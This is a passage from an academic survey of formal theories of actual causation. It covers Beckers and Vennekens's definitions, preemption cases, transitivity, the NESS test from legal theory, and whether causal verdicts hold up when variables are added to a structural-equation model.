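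They discuss one such choice openly. Instead of requiring that not-C would not have *produced* E, one could require that it would not have *contributed* to E. The two rarely come apart, and Beckers and Vennekens had to invent a case that separates them. Billy throws rocks at bottles whenever Suzy does not, and also whenever he feels like it:

BT = Feels or not ST

Today Billy feels like throwing, and he does. Suzy throws immediately afterwards, but harder, and her rock arrives first. According to the equation, her not throwing would have been sufficient for Billy's throw, so it would have contributed to the shattering. But his rock would already have left his hand by the time she failed to throw, so her inaction could not have produced his throw. Beckers and Vennekens think that this is essentially a case of late preemption and that Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering, which favours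 "not producing". They put little weight on the choice, since they know of no example in the literature where it matters.

### Early preemption becomes a switch

The definition's hardest result to accept is in the last row of the table. Trainee shot Victim and Supervisor never fired, yet under the definition Trainee's shot was not a cause of Victim's death. If Trainee had not shot, the failure to shoot would have produced Supervisor's shot, which would have produced the death. Shooting and not shooting therefore both produce Victim's death, just as flipping and not flipping the switch both produce the train's arrival.

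Beckers and Vennekens accept that almost everyone judges otherwise. In their own version Suzy breaks the bottle while Billy watches, ready to throw if she does not. They think people call her throw a cause because they don't really believe that the bottle was doomed. Who is to say that Billy would not have missed? In late preemption the story answers this, since Billy did throw and his aim was good. Here he never threw, so his accuracy has no value in the actual story, and a model that makes him certain to hit leaves out something that matters. They add variables for each child's accuracy:

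BS = SA or BA  
SA = ST and SAcc  
BA = BT and BAcc  
BT = not ST

The actual story specifies that Suzy threw accurately but does not specify BAcc. Beckers and Vennekens call a context with such gaps partial, and a way of filling the gaps a completion. Their method works whether there is no fact about how Billy would have thrown or there is one that we don't know. They then revise Asymmetry to require that if C is a cause of E, there is *at least one* completion in which not-C would not have been a cause of E. Without Suzy's throw, there are two completions to check.

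- With BAcc = 1, Billy hits, the bottle breaks, and her not throwing produces the shattering.
- With BAcc = 0, Billy misses and the bottle survives, so her not throwing produces no shattering.

The second possibility is enough to make her throw a cause. Beckers and Vennekens's earlier framework uses probabilities to express the same idea. Suzy hits with probability 0.9 and Billy with 0.8, and an effect depends on a cause if it would have had any chance of not occurring without the cause. If Billy throws only when Suzy does not, the bottle would have had a 0.2 chance of surviving without her throw, so the shattering depends on it.

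On this view, early preemption and switches have the same structure but differ in how much we trust the backup. We trust a railway track, or a brick wall in the path of a cricket ball, more than a boy's aim or an assassin's nerve. This explains quite well why people disagree about some of these stories, and why Halpern and Pearl discuss a track that might be out of order.

The obvious objection is that the story could stipulate that Supervisor can't miss or lose nerve. Beckers and Vennekens answer in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, the 2017 companion paper, that Trainee's shot would then not be a cause. They argue that our contrary intuition is no guide because we never truly imagine the story as stated. We would have to imagine a Trainee who can only shoot accurately or not shoot, and who could not miss on purpose or shout a warning to Victim. They also offer a realistic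 case of the same kind, in which Trainee flips the engineer's switch and the train kills Victim, who is tied to the rails beyond the point where the tracks rejoin. Here we do believe that the death was inevitable, and we don't think that flipping the switch caused it.

This example changes more than the reliability of the backup, however. The same train kills Victim whichever way the switch points, whereas the bullet that killed Victim in the original story came from Trainee's gun and would not have been fired if Trainee had not shot. That difference could explain the intuition just as well. A test of the reliability explanation would keep the shooting and improve the backup, for instance by replacing Supervisor with a machine that always kills Victim if Trainee holds fire. People would probably still say that Trainee's shot caused the death. Likewise, the late preemption story stipulates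 that Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, and everyone still calls Suzy's throw the cause.

The reply also makes the verdict depend on the wrong facts. Suppose an investigator examines Supervisor's unfired rifle after the killing and finds that it could not have failed. If Supervisor's nerve and aim were equally certain, the investigator would have to conclude that Trainee's shot was not a cause of death. If the rifle turned out to be jammed, the shot would be a cause. The rifle's condition is relevant to whether Victim could have survived, but it would be very strange for it to determine what killed Victim.

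The definition also needs a standard for how likely failure must be to count. Tracks do break, and if any chance of failure counts, flipping a switch is nearly always a cause. Beckers and Vennekens say that the modeller must decide case by case whether failure is a significant possibility. They admit that this is partly subjective but see that as a benefit, because people's intuitions diverge. They object that Hall's 2007 theory, which also distinguishes the cases by whether the backup could fail, lets us consider its failure even when we have evidence that it was reliable. Any switch then becomes a case of preemption once somebody adds a variable for the state of the track. Their own rule avoids this by requiring the modeller to follow the evidence, which is also why, oddly, the investigator's findings about the rifle matter.

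They find Brad Weslake's alternative the most acceptable. It treats early preemption as the case in which no variable stands between the candidate cause and the effect. Trainee's shot is then a cause in the model with three variables, but it stops being one if the model includes the bullet, which is no better as an account of what killed Victim. Björnsson, in *How effects depend on their causes, why causal transitivity fails*, observes that theories that handle preemption fairly well tend to have problems with failures of transitivity. Beckers and Vennekens have the opposite problem, since their definition handles the switch easily but needs more work to handle the shot.

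Beckers has since given up this defence. In 2021 he called the analysis of preemption problematic and described the appeal to probability as an attempt to justify it. He proposed a more discriminating test of whether a cause makes a difference, which counts the shot as a cause even when Supervisor cannot fail. This change is easier to reconcile with the four principles than with the definition. Asymmetry forbids counting both the shot and the failure to shoot as causes, but one can hold that Trainee's shot caused the death and that Trainee's failure to shoot would not have.

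### When causation is transitive

Asymmetry blocks Lewis's argument that Trainee's shot caused the death by way of the bullet. Beckers and Vennekens use the switch example to prove that Dependence, Asymmetry and Transitivity are inconsistent. Dependence and Transitivity make the flip a cause by way of the left-hand track. If the engineer had left the switch alone, the same argument would have made not flipping it a cause by way of the right-hand track, and Asymmetry doesn't allow both.

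When C causes D and D causes E, C usually causes E too, so rejecting transitivity altogether would be an overreaction. Beckers and Vennekens want to know when transitivity holds. They observe that in every counterexample in the literature they survey, dependence also fails to be transitive, as it does for the boulder and the hiker. They prove that, when E depends on D and D depends on C, E depends on C if and only if not-C would not have contributed to E.

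Suppose that E would have occurred even without C. D would then have been absent, since D depends on C. But E depends on D, so if an intervention removes D while C stays in place, E does not occur. If C is then removed as well, with D still absent, E occurs. Removing C has therefore brought E about by a route that does not go through D, so not-C contributes to E. In the hiker's case, the absence of a boulder contributes directly to survival, because there is then no boulder to hit the hiker. In the ordinary case, where Suzy throws alone, her not throwing would contribute nothing to a broken bottle, so her throw contributes to the shattering through the rock's arrival.

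Chains of dependence are not the only chains, though. Return to the right-handed terrorist whose bitten hand makes him push the detonator with his left, and give him an accomplice who pushes a second detonator at the same moment:

Bomb = LH or RH or Backup  
LH = Bite  
RH = not Bite

The explosion no longer depends on the left-handed push, because the accomplice's push would have been enough. The left-handed push is still a cause of the explosion, just as each of two simultaneous rocks is a cause. The bite is a cause of that push, but it is still not a cause of the explosion. Beckers and Vennekens therefore state the condition for causes in general: if C causes D, D causes E, and not-C would not have contributed to E, then C causes E. The bite fails this condition because without it the terrorist would have used his right hand, which would have contributed to the explosion. Informally, causation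 is transitive unless that would violate Asymmetry.

The condition also counts against some rivals. An assassin puts cyanide in Victim's coffee, and a second assassin adds a liquid that reacts with the coffee to form arsenic. Victim drinks lethal doses of both and dies. Nearly all the definitions that Beckers and Vennekens discuss make the liquid a cause of death, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition makes it part of one. Now change the chemistry, so that the liquid forms arsenic by reacting with the *cyanide*:

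Dies = Arsenic or Cyanide  
Arsenic = Liquid and Cyanide

The 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition no longer counts the liquid as a cause, and neither do the definitions of James Woodward and Weslake. To make the death depend on the liquid, one has to suppose there is no cyanide, but without cyanide there is no arsenic either. Yet in both versions somebody adds a liquid to poisoned coffee, creating a second lethal dose, and it is hard to see why the source of the arsenic should matter. Under the condition for transitivity, the liquid is a cause in both versions, because it caused the arsenic, the arsenic was a cause of death, and leaving the liquid out could never have helped to kill Victim.

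Beckers and Vennekens conclude that causation rests on some transitive relation that holds whenever dependence does and only when contribution does. C causes E when this relation holds between C and E and would not have held between not-C and E. They prove that any definition of this form satisfies Dependence, Contributing and Asymmetry, as well as the condition for transitivity. The simplest choice of relation is contribution, which gives the 2017 definition, where C causes E if C contributed to E and not-C would not have. That definition ignores timing, so in the symmetric model of late preemption it counts Billy's throw as a cause along with Suzy's. Production is the same kind of relation but excludes contributors that come too late, and using it in place of contribution gives the 2018 definition.

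## Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers had used something very close to Beckers and Vennekens's notion of contribution since 1959, when H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré published their book *Causation in the Law*. They needed it for cases that the "but for" test gets wrong. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causation in the Law* (2005), gives the example of two huntsmen who independently shoot a third person at the same moment. The victim would still have died if either one of them had not fired, so by that test neither shot caused the death. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition implies that the two shots together caused it. But unless the huntsmen acted together, this doesn't help a court, which has to establish the responsibility of each one separately.

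### From Mill to the NESS test

Hart and Honoré started from John Stuart Mill, who took the cause of an event to be all the conditions that together guarantee it. J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asked how one of those conditions can be a cause. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the fire. It was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient by itself, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place.

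Mackie called this an INUS condition, which stands for an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of P if P happens exactly when

(A and X) or Y

is true, and neither A nor X is sufficient for P by itself. Here A is the short circuit, X is the inflammable material and the missing sprinkler, and Y covers every other way for the house to catch fire. According to Mackie, someone who says that A caused P often implies four things:

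1. A is at least an INUS condition of P, which allows for cases where X or Y drops out of the formula.
2. A was present.
3. Everything in X was present.
4. Every sufficient condition in Y that doesn't include A was absent.

The fourth claim rules out each huntsman's shot as a cause, because the other shot was sufficient without it. The claim does allow some kinds of redundancy. In Mackie's example, a cricket team's wicket-keeper is injured, so he can't bat and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune would have lost the match, but the injury belongs to both sufficient sets, so it still counts as a cause of the defeat.

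In 1985 the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test, which does not include the fourth claim. Under this test, a condition is a cause of a result if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that actually held, even if another sufficient set also held. Each huntsman's shot belongs to a set that would have been enough without the other shot, so each is a cause. The test also covers a case in which five people each put a drop of poison in someone's coffee and three drops are enough to kill. Nobody's drop was needed, since four would have remained, but each drop is a necessary element of a sufficient set of three.

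Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, call this "weak necessity" to distinguish it from the "strong necessity" that the "but for" test requires. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the NESS test and that courts increasingly accept it once they know of it. But the test doesn't settle every hard case. In the polluted river where 80 kilograms kill the fish, company C's ten kilograms count as a cause under the test only if company D dumps ten as well.

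### Lawful and causal sufficiency

The NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) first interpret it as *lawful* sufficiency, where the conditions and the laws of nature together entail the result. This interpretation is too broad. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't cause the pole to have that height.

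The difference matters in one of Wright's own examples. A bridge collapses and blocks a river, so a ship can't reach port. A second bridge further upstream has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship if it had got that far. Wright says only the first bridge's collapse caused the delay, because the ship never reached the second bridge. Fumerton and Kress reply that the second bridge's collapse, the ship's position below it and the lack of any other route are together lawfully sufficient for the ship not to arrive. The second bridge's collapse is a necessary element of that set, so it passes the test.

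Wright answers that he means *causal* sufficiency, a notion he develops in the later article *Once More into the Bramble Bush* and explains using causal laws in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011). A causal law has an "if" part and a "then" part. The conditions in the "if" part bring about the "then" part immediately, whatever else is the case, and fewer conditions would not be enough. The law also has a direction, so the pole's height can bring about the shadow's length but not the reverse. A set of conditions is causally sufficient for a result when it makes up the "if" part of such a law and the result is the "then" part.

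Fumerton and Kress foresaw this answer and objected that a test which relies on causal laws is "nearly tantamount to defining causation as causation". That is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to explain causation in terms of something else, but it has much less force against a definition that uses structural equations, since Halpern and Pearl already take the equations to be causal. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, similarly reads Mackie's theory as taking physical causal connections for granted and explaining what we say about them when we make causal claims.

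Their other objection is harder to avoid. Suppose somebody plants a bomb in your house with a trigger that depends on the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years, and the element happens to decay after five minutes. If decay is truly random, no set of conditions guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb is not a necessary element of any sufficient set. Yet planting it plainly caused the damage, and it passes the "but for" test. Any definition based on sufficiency in a deterministic model has the same limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes a related complaint that reliable generalisations hardly exist outside simple physical processes, which would leave out disease and human decisions.

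### The NESS test in structural equations

Pearl found the intuition behind the test appealing but thought the language of logic inadequate to express it. Wright told Beckers that he was "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation" and sceptical of attempts to build accounts on structural equations. Beckers argues that their views were closer than they thought, because a structural equation is a set of causal laws. The equation E = A or B combines two directional laws, one from A = 1 to E = 1 and one from B = 1 to E = 1.

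The translation gives the previous section's definitions of contribution new names. A direct contributor, meaning a necessary member of a set of actual facts that guarantees the effect, is now called a *direct NESS cause*. A contributor, which is linked to the effect by a chain of direct NESS causes, is called a *NESS cause*. Beckers and Vennekens arrived at these definitions without knowing of the connection to Wright, and Beckers credits Alexander Bochman with pointing it out.

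To show that a NESS cause need not make a difference to the effect, Beckers uses the equation

E = (C and B) or (not C and A)

with A, B and C all equal to 1. The set {C = 1, B = 1} guarantees E = 1 whatever A is. The set {B = 1} does not, because E is 0 when C and A are both 0. So C = 1 is a NESS cause of E = 1. But if C were 0, the other half of the equation would take over, because A is 1, and E would still be 1. For the NESS test this second route is irrelevant, since nothing took it.

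The example has a consequence that Beckers doesn't mention. Let C = 1 mean that a switch sends a train down the left-hand track, B = 1 that the left-hand track is clear, and A = 1 that the right-hand track is clear. The set {A = 1, B = 1} guarantees that the train arrives, whichever way the switch is set, but B = 1 alone does not guarantee this. The clear right-hand track is therefore a NESS cause of the train's arrival, even though the train took the left-hand track.

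More detailed equations remove this result:

Left = C and B  
Right = not C and A  
E = Left or Right

Now A = 1 contributes to nothing, because C = 1 is enough to keep the train off the right-hand track. The bridge example works the same way. With Delay = Bridge1 or Bridge2, both collapses are NESS causes. Only the first collapse is a NESS cause if the model has a separate variable for being stopped at each bridge and the ship can be stopped at the second only after getting past the first. The equations can therefore express Wright's distinction between lawful and causal sufficiency, but only if the modeller includes the steps that led to the result.

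Beckers rejects three earlier attempts to formalise the test:

- Baldwin and Neufeld's definition (2004) depends on how one writes an equation. If E = A and B, and both are 0, it counts neither as a cause of E = 0. If one rewrites the equation as "not E = not A or not B", which means the same, it counts both.
- Halpern's (2008) denies that Supervisor's shot caused Victim's death in the story where Trainee loses nerve, although the death depends on it.
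- Bochman's (2018) also misses some cases of dependence and, unlike Wright's test, isn't transitive.

### Four assumptions

The 2017 Beckers–Vennekens definition can now be stated simply. C caused E if C is a NESS cause of E in the actual story and there is at least one alternative value with which C would not have been a NESS cause of E. Counterfactual dependence has the same form but a stronger condition, because the alternative value must be a NESS cause of a different value of E.

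This combination is surprising because people had treated the NESS test and the counterfactual approach as rivals. To locate the disagreement, Beckers separates four assumptions that the Halpern–Pearl definitions and their relatives share:

- **Formalism.** Structural equations can define causation accurately.
- **Dependence.** Counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation, though not necessary.
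- **Counterfactual.** If C = c caused E = e, then some other value of C would not have been sufficient for E = e.
- **Interventionism.** C caused E exactly when E depends on C under some intervention on other variables that meets certain further conditions. The definitions in this family differ over what those conditions are.

| Definition | Formalism | Dependence | Counterfactual | Interventionism |
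|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl and relatives | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| NESS | yes | yes | no | no |
| Beckers–Vennekens, 2017 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Counterfactual NESS | yes | yes | yes | no |

The NESS test fails the last two, as the example of the boulder and the hiker shows. Beckers's proof uses the equations E = D or not C and D = C, which fit this example if C is the boulder, D is ducking and E is survival. The boulder is a NESS cause of ducking, and ducking is a NESS cause of survival, so by this chain the boulder is a NESS cause of survival. But the absence of a boulder would also have been sufficient for survival, and no intervention on ducking makes the hiker's survival depend on there being a boulder.

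The 2017 definition avoids this verdict, because both the boulder and its absence would have contributed to survival. It still fails Interventionism, and the equations that Beckers uses to prove this deserve a story, which he doesn't give them. Without one redundant condition, they describe a hiker who faces two boulders at once:

Danger = Boulder1 or Boulder2  
Duck = Danger  
Survival = Duck or not Danger

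Suppose two boulders fall, and the hiker ducks and survives. The first boulder contributes to the danger, which contributes to the ducking, which contributes to survival. Without the first boulder, the second would have created the danger anyway, so the absence of the first would have contributed nothing. The definition therefore counts the first boulder as a cause of the hiker's survival, and likewise the second. It doesn't count a boulder that falls alone, and it doesn't count the danger, whose absence would also have kept the hiker alive. It can't be right that the hiker owes survival to each boulder when two fall, but not to the boulder when only one falls.

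### The Counterfactual NESS definition

Beckers changed the definition mainly because it implied that Trainee's shot did not cause Victim's death. The revised definition compares the routes by which shooting and not shooting lead to the death.

A *path* here is the list of variables between the cause and the effect in a chain of direct NESS causes. If there are none in between, the path is empty. A *subpath* of a path contains only variables that are on that path. The **Counterfactual NESS definition** then has two conditions:

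1. C = c is a NESS cause of E = e along some path p.
2. For some alternative value c′, C = c′ would not have been a NESS cause of E = e along p or any subpath of p.

The equations are Victim = Trainee or Supervisor and Supervisor = not Trainee. Trainee's shot leads directly to the death, so the path between them is empty. If Trainee had not fired, Supervisor would have, and the path to the death would have gone through Supervisor. The only subpath of the empty path is itself, and not firing doesn't lead directly to the death. The definition therefore counts Trainee's shot as a cause without using probability.

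Late preemption shows why condition 2 mentions subpaths. In Halpern and Pearl's equations, Suzy's throw leads to the shattering through SH, the variable for her rock's hit. If she didn't throw, SH would be 0, so Billy's rock would hit and BH would be 1. The path would then be SH, BH, which isn't a subpath of SH, so her throw is a cause. If only Billy throws, Suzy's *not* throwing is a NESS cause of the shattering along SH, BH, a verdict that Beckers calls unacceptable. Condition 2 avoids this verdict because her throwing would have led to the shattering along SH alone, which is a subpath of SH, BH.

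The definition gives the right answer in the rock-throwing example without any information about timing, but only with Halpern and Pearl's equations, which Beckers and Vennekens had rejected. In Beckers and Vennekens's symmetric model, where both rocks arrive, the definition counts both throws as causes.

More importantly, it also violates Asymmetry, one of the four principles that Beckers and Vennekens began with. Suppose the story of the assassins includes the bullet, so that Bullet = Trainee and Victim = Bullet or Supervisor. Shooting leads to the death along Bullet, and not shooting leads to it along Supervisor. Neither path is part of the other, so shooting would be a cause of the death if the trainee shot, and not shooting would be a cause if the trainee didn't. The railway switch has the same problem if each track has its own variable, because flipping the switch causes the arrival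 and so would leaving it alone. If a single variable represents which track the train takes, neither is a cause, because both paths go through that variable.

### Twelve definitions

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* uses the same intuition but not Wright's version of it. Pearl's 2000 book endorsed the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, but then moved on to more complicated notions and did not return to it. Beckers asks how many definitions one can get from the idea by spelling out "sufficient" and "necessary" in every natural way.

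He considers three strengths of sufficiency, illustrated by the example of the two rocks. Halpern and Pearl's equations for this example are BS = SH or BH, SH = ST, and BH = BT and not SH.

- **Direct sufficiency.** The facts guarantee the effect whatever values *all* other variables take. SH = 1 is directly sufficient for BS = 1. ST = 1 is not, since one could intervene to stop Suzy's rock in the air.
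- **Strong sufficiency.** The facts guarantee the effect along a *network*, a set of variables that includes the effect. They fix the value of everything in the network, whatever values the variables outside it take. ST = 1 is strongly sufficient for BS = 1 along SH, because it fixes SH at 1 and so BS at 1, whatever Billy's rock does.
- **Weak sufficiency.** If one sets the facts and leaves everything else alone, the effect follows. BT = 1 is weakly sufficient for BS = 1, because the bottle breaks whenever Billy throws. It isn't strongly sufficient, since which rock does the breaking depends on Suzy.

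Each kind of sufficiency can hold in every context or only in the actual one, which makes six notions. Necessity has two readings. On the *contrastive* reading, the set would stop being sufficient if the candidate cause took some other value. On the *minimal* reading, which is closer to Wright's, the set would stop being sufficient if one removed the candidate and left its value unspecified. Combining these notions gives twelve definitions, but many of them coincide.

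| Kind of sufficiency | Contrastive necessity | Minimal necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, actual context | the modified Halpern–Pearl definition | impossible to satisfy |
| Weak, every context | counts Billy's late throw as a cause | violates Dependence |
| Strong, actual or every context | Beckers's preferred definition | counts flipping the switch as a cause |
| Direct, actual or every context | allows only immediate causes | same as with contrastive necessity |

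The top row explains the equivalence with Halpern's definition. Setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, so any facts are weakly sufficient in the actual context for anything else that happened, and the sufficiency requirement is always met. Only contrastive necessity is left to check. It requires that the effect disappear when the candidate takes another value and some other variables stay at their actual values, which is the modified version of AC2. Minimal necessity can't work here, because the facts left after removing the candidate are always sufficient too.

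Beckers concludes that the modified definition, unlike the two earlier ones, captures Pearl's intuition. The proof is correct, but the result makes the definition look a little better than it is, because the definition fits the intuition only under a very weak notion of sufficiency. Under that notion, even an unrelated event, such as a sneeze in another town, is sufficient for the bottle to break.

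Two definitions can be ruled out on general grounds. Under the first, based on direct sufficiency, only variables in the effect's own equation can be causes, so Trainee's shot would stop being a cause once the model included the bullet. The second, which combines weak sufficiency in every context with minimal necessity, violates Dependence. Suppose that turning a car's key switches on the fuel pump, and that the engine starts only if the key is turned and the pump runs. The engine's starting depends on the pump, but turning the key is weakly sufficient by itself, so the pump is never a necessary element and doesn't count as a cause.

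Examples rule out two more definitions. The one that combines strong sufficiency with minimal necessity counts anything that is strongly sufficient by itself as a cause, so it counts flipping the switch as a cause of the train's arrival. The one that combines weak sufficiency in every context with contrastive necessity counts Billy's throw as a cause in late preemption.

Beckers prefers the remaining definition. C = c caused E = e if

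1. C = c, together with some other actual facts, is sufficient for E = e along a network, and
2. for some alternative value c′, C = c′ together with the same facts is not sufficient for E = e along that network or any part of it.

The definition also includes Halpern and Pearl's requirement that a cause contain nothing superfluous. With the bullet in the model, Trainee's shot is sufficient for the death along the network through Bullet. Not shooting is sufficient only along Supervisor, which isn't in that network, so the shot is a cause.

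### Choosing by Halpern and Pearl's examples

To choose between this definition and Halpern and Pearl's, Beckers uses their examples and relies almost entirely on their verdicts, to avoid being accused of favouring his own intuitions. He finds that this definition disagrees with the updated Halpern–Pearl definition on one example, in which a major and a sergeant both order an advance. The updated definition counts the sergeant's order as a cause, but this definition does not, in agreement with the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and most people.

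Beckers also finds one disagreement with the modified definition. In an example from Glymour and his co-authors, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they decide. If the last four agree and the first voter disagrees with them, the first voter decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three against, so it goes ahead. The modified definition makes every vote at least part of a cause, including the three votes against. Halpern agrees that only the first two votes should count as causes and adds variables to get that result, but Beckers reports that the preferred definition gets it without adding any.

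The first voter's vote for the round-up and the last three voters' votes against it together guarantee the round-up, whatever the second voter does. If the second voter is in favour, the first two agree, which settles it. If the second voter is against, the last four agree, so the first voter decides. If the third voter had been in favour, the four votes would no longer guarantee the round-up, because with the second voter against there would be a majority of three to two for staying. The third voter's vote *against* the round-up therefore meets both conditions for being a cause of it, and so do the fourth and fifth voters' votes. This is the same problem as with the unused railway track. So the example doesn't separate the two definitions, though it was the only one of Halpern's on which Beckers found them to differ.

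What remains is evidence from outside Halpern and Pearl's examples. In a case from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders a follower to join in a murder, the follower always obeys, and both shoot at once:

Death = Leader or Follower  
Follower = Leader

The death depends on the leader's shot, so under the modified definition that shot is the whole cause and the follower's shot isn't part of any cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "morally intolerable". Under the preferred definition, the follower's shot is a cause because it was sufficient by itself. Most people would probably agree. But according to Rosenberg and Glymour, Halpern accepts what his definition implies, so Beckers has to depart from his opponents' intuitions here.

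Beckers also varies the story of the prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In every version, A loads the gun and C shoots. The versions differ in whether B shoots and whether B's and C's actions affect each other. The table shows whether each definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of death, counting parts of causes as causes.

| Relation between B and C | Does B shoot? | Updated Halpern–Pearl | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Preferred definition |
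|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | yes | cause | cause | cause |
| B shoots because C does | yes | not a cause | not a cause | cause |
| C shoots because B does | yes | cause | cause | cause |
| independent | no | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| B holds fire because C shoots | no | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| C shoots because B holds fire | no | cause | cause | not a cause |

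The preferred definition gives the simple answer that loading the gun was a cause exactly when B fired it. This answer is better evidence than the vote, since it is hard to see why a gun that nobody fired would help kill someone in the last row but not in the fourth. It doesn't favour the preferred definition over the NESS test or the Counterfactual NESS definition, though, because all three give the same six answers.

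The paper opens by saying that examples alone can't produce agreement, but it relies on them to choose its definition. Its analysis of necessity and sufficiency rules out some candidates and leaves several, and Beckers uses examples to choose among those. He claims only that his definition does better than Halpern and Pearl's by their own standards, so someone who doubts those standards has no reason to accept it. The choice also depends on how Halpern and Pearl model the examples. The preferred definition gets the railway switch right because they use a single variable for the track. With a variable for each track, it counts flipping the switch as a cause.

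The two definitions that Beckers proposed at about the same time also conflict, for example in the case of the assassin whose liquid forms arsenic by reacting with the cyanide already in Victim's coffee. Under the Counterfactual NESS definition, the liquid is a cause of death, as Beckers and Vennekens had argued it should be. Under the preferred definition, the liquid is not a cause, because it is sufficient for the death only together with the cyanide, and the cyanide is sufficient without it. Beckers says that the Counterfactual NESS definition is in many ways a simplification of the other, and leaves their exact relation to future work.

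## Verdicts that should not depend on the choice of model

Beckers's preferred definition gives different verdicts on whether flipping the railway switch is a cause of the train's arrival, depending on whether the model has a separate variable for each track. The train does the same thing in both models. A modeller can describe almost any story in several ways, and a definition that works on models can give a different answer for each. Somebody who wants to know what caused the arrival then has to know which answer to believe.

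### A variable for Suzy's aim

Beckers found a worse case against the same definition. This time Billy throws his rock and breaks the bottle, and Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl's equations are:

BS = SH or BH  
SH = ST  
BH = BT and not SH

Here ST = 0 and BT = 1, so Billy's rock hits and BS = 1. Intuitively, Suzy's not throwing did not cause the bottle to shatter, and it is not a cause under the definition either. Her not throwing and Billy's throw are together sufficient for the shattering along the network of SH, BH and BS. But the definition excludes a cause if the alternative would have been sufficient along part of the same network. If Suzy had thrown, her rock would have hit, so the two throws would have been sufficient along SH and BS.

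Now add the obvious fact that Suzy's rock hits only if her aim is accurate:

SH = ST and SAcc

Suzy's rock still can't hit if she doesn't throw, whatever the value of SAcc, but her throwing no longer guarantees a hit, because SAcc lies outside the network and may take either value. The bottle would break in any case, but the two throws no longer determine which rock breaks it, and sufficiency along a network requires them to determine every variable in it. Both conditions now hold, so Suzy's not throwing becomes a cause of the shattering.

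Beckers accepts that this result is wrong. It arises only if SAcc is endogenous, which he thinks is arguably not the best choice. He would rather leave SAcc out and let SH take either value when Suzy throws. His 2025 definition allows equations that permit more than one value, and it gives the right verdict even with SAcc in the model.

The Counterfactual NESS definition has a similar problem. If Suzy's aim was off, throwing would not have contributed to the shattering, whereas not throwing contributes by keeping SH at 0. So the definition counts her not throwing as a cause exactly when throwing would have changed nothing.

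### Adding variables

More than one of the competing models may be correct. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock take a causal model to represent objective features of the world. Once somebody has chosen the variables, there is a correct set of equations for them, which one can in principle test by intervening. This doesn't determine which variables to choose. If Suzy's aim is good, the models with and without SAcc agree about every intervention on the variables they share. Halpern and Hitchcock have also granted that the choice of variables is partly subjective and can affect what counts as a cause.

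More detail does not always help either. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the boulder was not a cause of the hiker's survival, because without a boulder nothing could hit the hiker. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, discuss a model that separates the boulder's coming loose from its rolling towards the hiker:

Rolls = Loose  
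Duck = Loose  
Hit = Rolls and not Duck  
Survival = not Hit

If we hold Rolls at its actual value, 1, and set Loose to 0, the hiker doesn't duck and the boulder hits. The boulder's coming loose is therefore now a cause of the hiker's survival. To avoid this, Halpern discounts situations that are less normal than the actual one. A situation in which the boulder rolls without having come loose is less normal because it violates the equations.

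Andreas and Günther show that the remedy fails if the model includes a second boulder, which in fact stays where it is, so that Rolls = Loose or Loose2. If the second boulder had come loose instead of the first, the hiker would not have ducked and would have been hit. That situation violates no equation and seems normal enough, so the first boulder coming loose again counts as part of a cause of the hiker's survival. They find this odd, since the new variable only represents something that didn't happen.

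But both changes of verdict are partly due to the equations, in which the hiker ducks when the first boulder comes loose rather than when a boulder rolls. With Duck = Rolls, neither change occurs.

Halpern proved that under an earlier version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, the answer to "Is this a cause?" can alternate between yes and no infinitely often as variables are added to a model, even if each addition is conservative, meaning that it preserves all the relations among the old variables. Under suitable assumptions about normality, the answer can change from yes to no but not back again.

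The modified definition without normality is stable in the opposite direction, at least for single-variable causes. If the effect depends on the cause while certain variables are held at their actual values, it still does after a conservative addition, because the old variables respond to those interventions as before. So a positive verdict survives every conservative addition, but adding another variable might always turn a negative verdict into a positive one.

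### Inessential variables

*A model-invariant theory of causation* (Gallow 2021) requires a theory to give the same answer about whether C caused E in any two correct models that contain both. The paper's 2018 draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, considers two alternatives. One is to call C a cause if at least one correct model shows that it is, but then it would be very hard to establish that something is *not* a cause. The other is to require every correct model to show it, which would make it just as hard to establish that something is a cause.

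The requirement needs some account of which models are correct. Gallow's draft holds that a correct model remains correct after one deletes an **inessential** variable. There are two ways to delete a variable, and they apply to different variables:

- If no other variable in the model determines it, write its actual value into the equations.
- If it has one parent (a variable in its own equation) and at most one child (a variable whose equation mentions it), and the parent isn't also in the child's equation, replace it in the child's equation with the right-hand side of its own.

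A variable is inessential if, after it is deleted, every remaining variable can still take all its values. Suppose a match lights if someone strikes it and oxygen is present. When there is oxygen, deleting it leaves Lights = Strike, so oxygen is inessential. When there is none, deleting it leaves Lights = 0, so the match could never light, and oxygen is essential.

The story of the assassins shows how much this asks of a definition. Its fullest model was:

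Victim = Bullet or Supervisor  
Bullet = Trainee  
Supervisor = not Trainee

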